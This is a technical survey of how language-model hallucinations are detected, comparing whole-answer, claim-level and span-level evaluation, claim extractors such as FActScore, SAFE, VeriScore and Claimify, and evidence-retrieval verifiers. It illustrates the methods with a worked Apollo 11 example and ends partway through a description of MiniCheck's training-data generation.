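# Detecting hallucinations in open-ended answers and in given passages: evaluation settings and metrics

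## The two tasks: judging a whole answer and finding errors in a passage

Large language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the model's sources don't support. Most efforts to detect them either judge a whole answer, usually by splitting it into short statements and checking each one, or mark the exact words that are wrong in a given passage. The two tasks need different test data and different scores, and a system that does well at one may do badly at the other.

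### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for content that the source article does not support. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source text, many people used it for any fluent statement that is wrong about the world. A definition that covers all these uses is content in a model's output that is false or that the designated evidence does not support.

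That definition combines factuality and faithfulness. A statement is factual if it agrees with facts about the world, and faithful if a source text supplied with the task supports it, whether or not the source is right. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) makes the same distinction between outputs that diverge from real-world facts and outputs that contradict, ignore or add to the input.

A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but one computer-written summary correctly called it the 2016 election. Conversely, if a source gave Neil Armstrong's age at the Moon landing as 39, when he was 38, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful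 but false.

Researchers disagree about whether to count true but unsupported information as an error. Maynez and colleagues would accept it where it improves a summary. That would have excused few of the additions in their data, since over 90% of the information that models added from outside the article was wrong, though the summarisers of 2020 were far weaker than today's models. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) took the stricter view in *RAGTruth*, a dataset covering retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied in its prompt. Their annotators marked any detail missing from those documents, such as a police officer's name, even if it might be true. They tagged such details separately, so that a user with a more lenient rule can drop them.

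The choice of reference can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads that "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone working on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone working on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want every benchmark to specify what it treats as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Their own definition counts only claims that are false against the chosen reference, not claims whose truth is unknown. The RAGTruth annotators would mark many of those unknown claims, so the same sentence can be labelled a hallucination in one dataset but not in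 another.

### Inputs, evidence and outputs

| | Judging an open-ended answer | Finding errors in a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A question and a free-form answer, often several paragraphs long, with no single correct wording | A text, usually with the source it should follow |
| Evidence | The evaluator usually has to find it | The task usually supplies it |
| Output | A verdict on the answer, or a score such as the share of its claims that hold | The start and end of each wrong stretch of text, or an empty list |
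| Typical use | Comparing models, filtering answers | Correcting text, supplying training signals |

Much of the difficulty in judging an open-ended answer is finding evidence to check it against. A biography written from a model's memory, for example, comes with no source document. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia as the source and defines its score as support by Wikipedia, not truth in general. It also splits each answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, because a long answer nearly always contains both correct and incorrect information.

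*SOPO* (2026) formally defines the passage task. The detector receives a source document and a response and returns a set of spans. A span is a continuous stretch of text, given by the position of its first character and the position just after its last. If the response has no errors, the correct output is the empty set, so a detector fails if it marks anything in the response.

Researchers usually give verdicts on long answers and mark error spans in sourced passages, but this pairing is not required. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to mark spans in open-ended answers, with web documents as evidence. Omissions are harder to mark this way. An evaluator can mark down a whole answer for leaving out an important fact, but a span detector has no words to mark. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional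 Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) therefore left dropped content unannotated when they labelled errors in translations.

### One passage, three results

The following passage adapts an example from Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*:

> Apollo 11 launched from Kennedy Space Center on 16 July 1969. Neil Armstrong, 39, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, landed on the Moon four days later, and Armstrong was the first to walk on it.

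Their source text gives Armstrong's age as 38 and Aldrin's as 39, and it agrees with everything else. The passage makes eight claims:

1. Apollo 11 took off from Kennedy Space Center.
2. It took off on 16 July 1969.
3. Armstrong was 39.
4. Aldrin was 39.
5. Armstrong landed on the Moon.
6. Aldrin landed on the Moon.
7. The landing came four days after the launch.
8. Armstrong was the first to walk on the Moon.

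Only claim 3 is false. Judged as a whole answer, the passage fails because it contains a hallucination. Judged by claims, it scores 87.5%, because seven of the eight are true. A span detector should return only the two-character span "39" after Armstrong's name, which runs from position 82 to position 84, counting from zero. The error rate is therefore 100% by answer, 12.5% by claim and about 1% by character (2 of 185).

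Real datasets show gaps of this size. In the part of RAGTruth where models describe a business from structured data, 68.6% of the answers contain at least one hallucination. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reports that in the test answers from that part, on average about 4% of an answer's words lay inside a marked span.

The Apollo error is easy to mark because one number is wrong in one place. The original version by Peisakhovsky and colleagues is harder to mark. Its summary gives 16 July, the launch date, as the date of the landing, so the date is attached to the wrong event but no single word is wrong by itself. The problem is worse in medical text. For *MedHal-Loc* (2026), an expert reviewed 18 naturally occurring hallucinations and accepted only one as having a clean span. Most reversed the conclusion of the whole answer. A benchmark that needs exact spans will tend to leave such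 errors out, so its scores reflect how well systems detect errors that are easy to locate.

### Counting hits and misses

Benchmarks score a detector against gold annotation, the reference labels that human annotators usually supply. A positive is an item the detector flags as hallucinated. Suppose a detector checks 200 claims, of which 20 are false:

| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
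| Detector flags it | 15 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Detector passes it | 5 false negatives | 170 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, here 15 / (15 + 10) = 0.60. Recall is the share of wrong items that the detector flagged, here 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and it is low if either one is low.

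The 170 true negatives appear in none of these formulas. They do count towards accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are right. This detector's accuracy is 92.5%, but a detector that flags nothing would reach 90% without finding any errors. Huang and Lane chose F1 for their benchmark partly because correct text, which is most of the text, does not dominate the score.

The items can be answers, claims, characters or whole spans. With whole spans, as in *ToolHACE* (2026), a marked span that matches no annotated span is a false positive, and an annotated span that nothing matches is a false negative; how much overlap makes a match is a separate choice. What the items are matters a good deal. Here are four possible detector outputs on the Apollo passage, scored once by the whole-answer verdict and once by characters:

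| What the detector marks | Whole-answer verdict | Character precision | Character recall | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's "39" | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both ages | Right | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Aldrin's "39" only | Right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | Wrong | Undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The detector that marks only Aldrin's age reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a whole-answer score cannot show this. *MedHal-Loc* found the same problem in a medical detector, AdaTriple+. The detector had the second-best average F1 of the systems compared for deciding whether a response contained an error, but it located the errors no better than chance.

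Niu and colleagues tested the same detectors on RAGTruth at judging whole answers and at finding the hallucinated characters within them. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to find hallucinations, reached an F1 of 63.4% on answers and 28.3% on characters. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model that they had trained on their own annotations, reached 78.7% and 52.7%. Both models are old now, so the drop from answers to characters is more useful than the scores themselves. The drop reflects more than difficulty, however, because errors make up a much smaller share of characters than of answers. A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the share of items with errors, which is high for answers and close to zero for characters.

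Precision has a second meaning in this field. Min and colleagues report factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. This score measures the model that wrote the answer, with higher scores meaning fewer errors, while a detector's precision measures the detector. The Apollo passage has a factual precision of 0.875 regardless of which detector is used.

### Which task suits which use

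Comparing models calls for a verdict or score on whole answers, since the aim is one number per model. Even then the unit affects the ranking. The chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which dates from the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports two error rates for each of four models:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
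|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o when errors are counted by claim, but slightly worse when they are counted by answer, perhaps because its answers made more claims and so had more chances to contain an error. These gaps are small enough that they may be noise, and neither column alone supports a confident ranking of the two models. gpt-5-thinking leads in both error columns.

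Filtering also requires deciding whether to show or withhold the whole answer, and a span detector can provide that decision. Niu and colleagues took pairs of answers from two weak models and used their trained detector to choose between them. Choosing at random gave a hallucinated answer 52.4% of the time. Choosing the answer with fewer marked spans reduced this to 41.1%, and accepting only answers with no marked spans reduced it to 19.3%, although only 328 of the 450 questions had such an answer.

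Whole-answer detectors are still useful. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a detector that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses the highest token score as the score for the whole answer. It was competitive with detectors trained on whole answers, but some of those performed well enough to suggest that an answer can contain signs of error that no single token shows.

To correct a text, an editor has to know where the error is. The Apollo passage needs only one number changed, but an editor given only a failed verdict would have to rewrite all 185 characters. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to mark errors and rewrite them. Its edits raised the FActScore of ChatGPT's answers by 3.3% and that of answers from a smaller model, Alpaca 13B, by 9.3%.

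Training can also use the location of errors. Zhou and colleagues worked on translation between languages with little training data, where many example sentences are partly wrong. They used token labels to exclude the suspect words from training, so the model learned only from the rest of each sentence.

### From consistency checks to claims and spans

Early automatic checks of summaries mostly gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary agreed with its article. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model to give this verdict for each sentence, with a side task of extracting the inconsistent words. A year later, Maynez and colleagues had people mark unsupported spans in 2,500 summaries. Zhou and colleagues, in work revised in 2021, instead predicted a label for every token and reached an average F1 of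 about 0.6. In 2023, the focus turned to individual claims. Min and colleagues pointed out that a biography with two thirds of its facts supported and one with only a tenth supported would both score zero under a strict verdict. In 2024, Mishra and colleagues and Niu and colleagues applied span marking to chatbot output, and RAGTruth alone contains nearly 18,000 annotated answers.

"Fine-grained" has several meanings in this literature. In Min and colleagues' title it refers to claims, and in Mishra and colleagues' title it refers to spans, each with an error type and a suggested correction. Peisakhovsky and colleagues use it for any unit smaller than the whole output, including entities and question-answer pairs, and their own detectors return written descriptions of each error. Two systems that report a "fine-grained F1" may therefore be counting different things, and Belikova and Rykov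 (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that headline scores from different units are not directly comparable. "Claim-level" and "span-level" are safer terms. A claim-level result counts verdicts on statements that a reader could check one at a time, while a span-level result compares the stretches of text a system marked with those that annotators marked.

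## Splitting an open-ended answer into claims

A claim-level score depends on the list of claims as well as on the answer. Evaluators usually prompt a language model to extract the claims, and two prompts can produce different lists from the same text. The main extractors date from 2023 to 2025 and are still in use. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses three of them, SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFact, as baselines.

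### From text to a list of claims

Extraction has up to five steps, though many systems merge or skip some of them:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Extract the claims that each sentence makes.
3. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, which researchers call decontextualisation.
4. Drop what nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and fiction.
5. Remove duplicates, including any claim that another claim already implies.

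The second sentence of the Apollo passage yields fragments such as "Armstrong landed on the Moon four days later" and "Armstrong was the first to walk on it". A verifier given only these fragments cannot determine what "later" and "it" refer to, so the third step rewrites them as "Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon four days after the launch of Apollo 11" and "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon".

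Armstrong's age needs the same treatment, although the missing context is easier to overlook. He turned 39 on 5 August 1969, sixteen days after the landing. "Neil Armstrong was 39" was true for the next year, so a verifier could find good evidence for it and miss the only error in the passage. The claim has to include the date, as in "Neil Armstrong was 39 when he landed on the Moon in July 1969".

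The fourth step removes nothing from this passage, but it would remove a sentence such as "It was humanity's finest hour". The fifth step would remove "Armstrong walked on the Moon" if the extractor had returned it, because the claim that he was the first person to walk there already implies it.

### Small claims and large claims

With the eight small claims listed earlier, the passage scores 7/8 = 0.875. An extractor could just as reasonably return four larger ones:

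| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Apollo 11 launched from Kennedy Space Center on 16 July 1969 | True |
| Neil Armstrong, 39, landed on the Moon four days later | False |
| Buzz Aldrin, 39, landed on the Moon four days later | True |
| Armstrong was the first to walk on the Moon | True |

The score is now 3/4 = 0.75, although the text is the same. A larger claim fails if any part of it is false, so the correct landing is counted as wrong along with the wrong age. Merging claims can also raise a score. If three of eight small claims were false and all three were in one of four larger claims, the score would rise from 5/8 = 0.625 to 3/4 = 0.75.

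There is no natural smallest claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. The sentence splits into one claim per state, but those claims could be split further, down to "California exists".

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much extractors differ on the same text. They ran several extractors on existing biographies that 12 models had each written of 500 people. Their measure, DecompScore, counts the claims per biography that were supported by the sentence they came from. It ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 across extractors and was highest for their own method, which breaks a sentence into single properties and relations. FActScore also varied with the extractor, and their method gave lower values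 than most others. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the instruction, because two prompts with the same examples but different instructions both produced about 32 supported claims per biography.

Wanner and colleagues prefer the extractor with the highest DecompScore, which is questionable because adding trivial claims also raises the count. Their other recommendation, to drop any claim that its source sentence does not support, is safer. One extractor, based on a grammatical parser, turned a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without a filter, that mistake counts against the model that wrote the biography. Filtering raised FActScore in all but 4 of 84 comparisons.

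### Biographies, pronouns and uncheckable content

Min and colleagues chose biographies for FActScore because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements. A program split each biography into sentences, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke each sentence into facts. For the human-scored part of the study, annotators then revised the lists of facts. They split InstructGPT's facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they often wanted larger claims than the model produced. The automatic version of FActScore uses the model's lists unrevised. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts, or about 4.4 per sentence.

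Every fact has equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps this assumption. One sentence in the data lists television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared. The claim "ASAP is a TV show" counts as much as the claim that she appeared in it. Wikipedia does not support the claim that she appeared in another of the programmes. The annotators marked the claim that this programme is a TV show as irrelevant, because it matters only if she was in it.

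FActScore's extractor has no step for resolving pronouns. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that it produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This does limited harm in FActScore, where the verifier searches only the subject's Wikipedia page, but in a web search "his" could refer to anyone.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, adds two steps to FActScore's extraction. One rewrites vague references, and the other removes claims irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also removed some checkable claims, and that the extra steps were slow and expensive.

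VeriScore is designed for answers that mix facts with other content. An explanation of plant pigments, for example, might include the line "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". No source will support an analogy, so an extractor that keeps everything lowers the score of a model that has made no factual error. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with any details of time, place and identity it needs. Some claims are long because they would lose their meaning if split, such as the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

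VeriScore also resolves pronouns during extraction. The prompt gives the model one sentence to extract claims from, up to three sentences before it and one after it, and the question if there was one. With this prompt, GPT-4 extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from short stories.

Three raters each compared the lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, they were asked to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check, to save time and money. The result is good evidence that VeriScore filters out uncheckable content, but the raters did not have to look for facts that VeriScore had missed.

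### Three tests of an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson propose tests that count omissions as well as bad claims:

- Entailment: if the source text is true, the claim must be true as well.
- Coverage: the claims should include the checkable information and leave out the rest.
- Decontextualisation: a claim should carry any context that would change its verdict.

They measure coverage on pieces of a sentence. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two checkable pieces (the numbers of stars and stripes) and one opinion (that the flag is iconic). An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" keeps the opinion but loses both numbers. It would still pass a test that checked only whether it had found something to check in the sentence.

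The test for decontextualisation checks whether missing context affects the result when a verifier uses a claim. Suppose a sentence says that John Smith supported government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim is readable on its own, but a search might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare, which could lead to a verdict of false. The test writes a second version with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both and compares the verdicts. The shorter claim fails if the verdicts differ because it lacks context. It also fails if both versions are supported but the evidence for the shorter one does not support the longer one. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might find evidence that Miller designs buildings, when the original sentence meant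 that he was the architect of an immigration policy.

Their own extractor, Claimify, works in four stages. A program first splits the answer into sentences. A language model then discards sentences with nothing to check and trims mixed sentences to their checkable part. Next, the model looks for ambiguous words or grammar and tries to resolve the ambiguity using the question and nearby sentences. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. This happened to 3.2% of sentences when the model was GPT-4o. Finally, the model splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in brackets so that readers can see what was added.

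The study used 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators marked which of their 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and GPT-4o did the finer grading. Besides SAFE and VeriScore, the comparison included DnD, which splits and rewrites sentences in a single prompt:

| Extractor | Claims entailed | Checkable pieces covered | Coverage, macro F1 | Good decontextualisation outcomes (Google) |
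|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 56.2% | 78.4% |

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for including checkable pieces and one for leaving out uncheckable ones. VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the text, but they missed 44% of the checkable material. DnD missed the least checkable material, but it also kept most of the uncheckable material.

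The differences in decontextualisation are small. With Bing in place of Google, Claimify's lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. Claimify's advantage is in coverage, and most of it comes from the stage that selects checkable content, without which its macro F1 fell to 54.4%. The coverage figures exclude the 19% of sentences, probably the harder ones, where GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to check. Claimify's designers also ran the comparison themselves, on only one dataset.

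### Lost conditions and relations

A model answering a question about gold wrote that the price could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the drop without the condition, which changed the prediction. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such faults in 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators found 12.7% of the claims incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% made a comparison with one side missing. Answers yielded an average of 24.5 claims each, with another 1.24 claims about relations of time or cause missing.

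Leaving a relation out of the list of claims can hide an error. In the Apollo passage, the seventh small claim is that the landing came four days after the launch. Without that claim, the passage scores 6/7 = 0.857. If the passage had read "nine days", the score would be 6/8 = 0.75 with the full list but still 0.857 without the seventh claim.

VeriFact keeps SAFE's extraction and adds a repair stage. A word-matching program finds stretches of the answer that no claim covers. Three language models then look for incomplete claims, and for relations of time or cause in the uncovered stretches. If at least one of the three flags a problem, a model adds the missing context to the incomplete claim or writes a new claim for the missing relation. Each model alone agreed only weakly with the annotators, but together they found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations. False alarms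 matter less than misses, because rewriting a claim that was already complete usually does not damage it.

Liu and colleagues then compared extractors on answers chosen because they contained many such faults. Incomplete claims made up 22.5% of VeriFact's claims, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 70.4% of FActScore's. VeriFact missed 0.76 relations per answer, compared with 1.22 for SAFE. GPT-4o was both one of VeriFact's three judges and the grader, which could have favoured VeriFact, but a version without GPT-4o still had only 26.3% incomplete claims.

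Incomplete claims tend to make an answer look better than it is. When people repaired such claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Among those, far fewer were supported after the repair, and more were contradicted.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can raise its score by adding true but uninformative statements. Adding eight statements such as "Neil Armstrong was a person" to the Apollo passage would raise its score from 7/8 to 15/16, or 0.94, without correcting the error. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated facts.

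Their remedy, Core, selects claims between extraction and verification. It starts from stock statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A model estimates the probability *p* that a claim is true given such a statement, and the claim's weight is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a claim with *p* = 0.99 weighs 0.01 and a claim with *p* = 0.05 weighs 3.0. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also checks that the source text supports the claims it picks, and it excludes claims that follow from a stock statement. Verification then proceeds as usual on the claims that remain:

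| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 with trivial facts scores 28 points higher than normal Mistral. Repetition helps GPT-2 much less, perhaps because a model needs to know at least one true fact to repeat. With Core, normal Mistral ranks first again in every comparison.

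### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims one at a time misses errors in their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a woman who leaves her violent partner and later goes out with another man. If a text puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

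MontageLie is a test set built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote a fluent text in the new order. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in the wrong order. At the hardest of four levels, the share is 5% to 15%, or 3 to 6 of the 45 pairs in a story with ten events.

The measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that an evaluator scores a faithful text higher than a reordered one. FActScore averaged 0.50 over the four levels, the same as guessing, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.64 when it compared the whole text with the source.

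Their remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts and lowers the score for each reversed pair. DoveScore reached an AUROC of 0.65, much higher than FActScore but only very slightly higher than whole-text evaluation. At the hardest level, it did slightly worse than the best whole-text evaluator. Current models would probably compare whole texts better than GPT-4o-mini, but a stronger verifier alone would not fix FActScore, because it would still check one claim at a time.

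### How far the extractor changes a result

The largest differences come from medical answers, which are full of advice, conditions and sympathy. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, ran three extractors on two sets of answers. The first set held 300 chatbot answers, which a Llama model had written by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit. The second came from people on Yahoo! Answers. MedScore, the authors' own extractor, uses medical examples and instructions to keep conditions attached to claims. GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge:

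| Extractor | Claims per chatbot answer | Chatbot answers with no claims | Score, chatbot answers | Score, Yahoo answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 32.0% | 35.4% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 81.9% | 78.0% |

The same chatbot answers can score 32% or 82% for factuality, depending on which extractor splits them into claims. Much of the gap comes from claims such as "I spoke to your doctor", which FActScore extracts and GPT-4o tends to mark as false. In a hand check of three answers, only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. The gap also depends on the verifier, and the three extractors' scores were all between 81% and 94% when a model checked the claims against the doctors' original replies.

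The choice of extractor can even change which set of answers scores higher. The chatbot answers score higher with VeriScore, while the Yahoo answers score higher with FActScore and MedScore. This reversal is weak evidence, because VeriScore found no claims in 54% of the Yahoo answers and leaves those out of its score, so the extractors' scores cover different sets of answers. With two other verifiers, the chatbot answers scored higher with all three extractors.

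Jiang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using the same biographies and verifier throughout. With FActScore's extractor, Mistral with trivial facts scores 83.0% and Mistral with repeated facts scores 78.0%. With the finer extractor that Wanner and colleagues designed, the order reverses, with scores of 75.9% and 78.1%. Normal Mistral's score barely changes, from 54.0% to 53.9%. Changing the extractor can therefore shift one model's score and leave another's almost unchanged, so no fixed correction converts scores from one extractor to another. A comparison should use the same extractor for every model and report the number of claims per answer and the share of answers that yielded no claims.

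## Finding evidence and judging each claim

Once an evaluator has a list of claims, it needs evidence on each one and a verifier, a model that decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Poor evidence limits even a good verifier. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested several systems on four sets of human-written claims. Replacing the retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. The prompted language models were from the Llama 3.1 family, which is now old, but a newer verifier still cannot use a page that the search missed.

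### Encyclopedia, web or supplied document

A fixed encyclopedia, such as Wikipedia in FActScore, takes few resources to search and gives repeatable results, but it has gaps. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page supports this claim, but FActScore marks it as unsupported because it checks only Flaherty's page, which does not name the director.

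Web search covers far more, but its results change, so the same answer may get a different score next month. A supplied document removes the need to search, but the verdict then covers only faithfulness. The three kinds of evidence also fail in different ways:

| Problem with the source | Fixed encyclopedia | Live web search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the fact | A true claim fails | Another page may fill the gap | The claim fails, which is correct for faithfulness |
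| It is outdated | Recent facts fail and old ones pass | Old and new pages may conflict | An outdated claim passes |
| It is wrong | A false claim passes | The verifier has to choose between pages | A false claim passes, which is correct for faithfulness |

Evaluators often check a research report written by an AI agent against the papers the report cites. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out that a claim can pass this check even if later research has overturned the cited paper. It is unclear how often this happens.

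Irrelevant evidence can be worse than none. The test sets used by Usmanova and colleagues include ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with a collection of 394,000 scientific abstracts. On this set, adding search results made the Llama models less accurate. A trained classifier that saw only the claim was the most accurate, at 61.8%, which suggests that the answer can be partly predicted from the wording of the claims.

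### SAFE's search loop

SAFE checks each claim with Google Search:

1. A language model writes a search query for the claim.
2. Google returns results, and SAFE keeps the short snippets of text that come with them.
3. The model writes another query in light of what it has found. By default, it makes five searches in total.
4. The model reads all the results and decides whether they support the claim.

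For example, to check the claim "Neil Armstrong was 39 when he landed on the Moon in July 1969", the model might first search for Armstrong's age at the landing and find only his date of birth, 5 August 1930. It might next search for the date of the landing and find 20 July 1969. The model can then work out that he was 38, so the verdict should be "not supported" and the other three searches would add nothing.

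Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full access to the internet judged each claim, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The comparison included BAFE, their own evaluator, which checks Wikipedia first and makes one Google search if Wikipedia does not support the claim:

| Evaluator | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
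|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The costs and times are now mainly of historical interest, and the times assume that SAFE checks claims one after another. FActScore's agreement is low partly because the annotators could use any source, not only Wikipedia. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues think the additional text sometimes distracted the model. BAFE passes a claim if either source seems to support it, so a false claim also has two chances to pass.

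*FIRE* (2024) describes a loop in which the model searches only when it is unsure of the verdict. This cut the cost of running the model by a factor of 7.6 on average and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5, and slightly improved accuracy.

### FaStFact

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changed three parts of the process, starting with extraction. It extracts claims from chunks of many sentences, which takes fewer model calls and makes repeated claims easier to spot. The number of claims came closest to the human count when chunks ranged from 28 sentences to the whole answer.

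The second change is a confidence check before any search. As the model extracts each claim, it also labels it from memory as supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. FaStFact accepts any of the first three labels without a search if the model gave that label a high enough probability. Wan and colleagues give the example of a biography of Chaim Malinowitz. The model was 90% confident that he was an Orthodox rabbi, so FaStFact did not search for that claim. The model's confidence was 20% and 50% on the other two claims, one about his death and one about the congregation he led. FaStFact searched for both and labelled neither as supported, although the model had initially labelled one of them "supported".

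Checking a claim without searching for evidence saves money but relies on what the model learned in training. If the same model wrote the answer, it may repeat its error with high confidence, and there will be no search results to correct it.

The third change is to download whole web pages instead of using only search snippets. A snippet averages about 24 words and often breaks off mid-sentence, while the pages FaStFact downloads average about 7,050 words. A word-matching program selects the passages closest to the claim, and the verifier reads only those.

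To test FaStFact, Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 question-answer pairs, 80 from each of five existing sets. Annotators corrected both the claims and the verdicts. The score here combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of whether the number of claims is right:

| Evaluator | Average score (human: 0.792) | Average error in number of claims | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
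| FaStFact | 0.780 | 3.4 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 9.1 | 4,480 |

FaStFact comes closest to the human score, though FacTool, an earlier evaluator, uses fewer tokens. The overall match is close partly because FaStFact's errors cancel out. It scores biographies too high (0.677, compared with 0.522 from annotators) and a set of essays, advice and open-ended questions too low (0.774, compared with 0.889). The annotators also seem to have started from the claims FaStFact extracted, since the results count how many claims they removed, added, revised and left unchanged. That would favour FaStFact over evaluators that split the text differently.

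### Small verifiers and prompted models

Once the evidence is available, the verifier's job is to read a document and a claim and decide whether one supports the other. A small model can learn to do this, but it needs thousands of labelled examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes two ways to generate them. One starts from a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when a reader combines them.
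3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the pair becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

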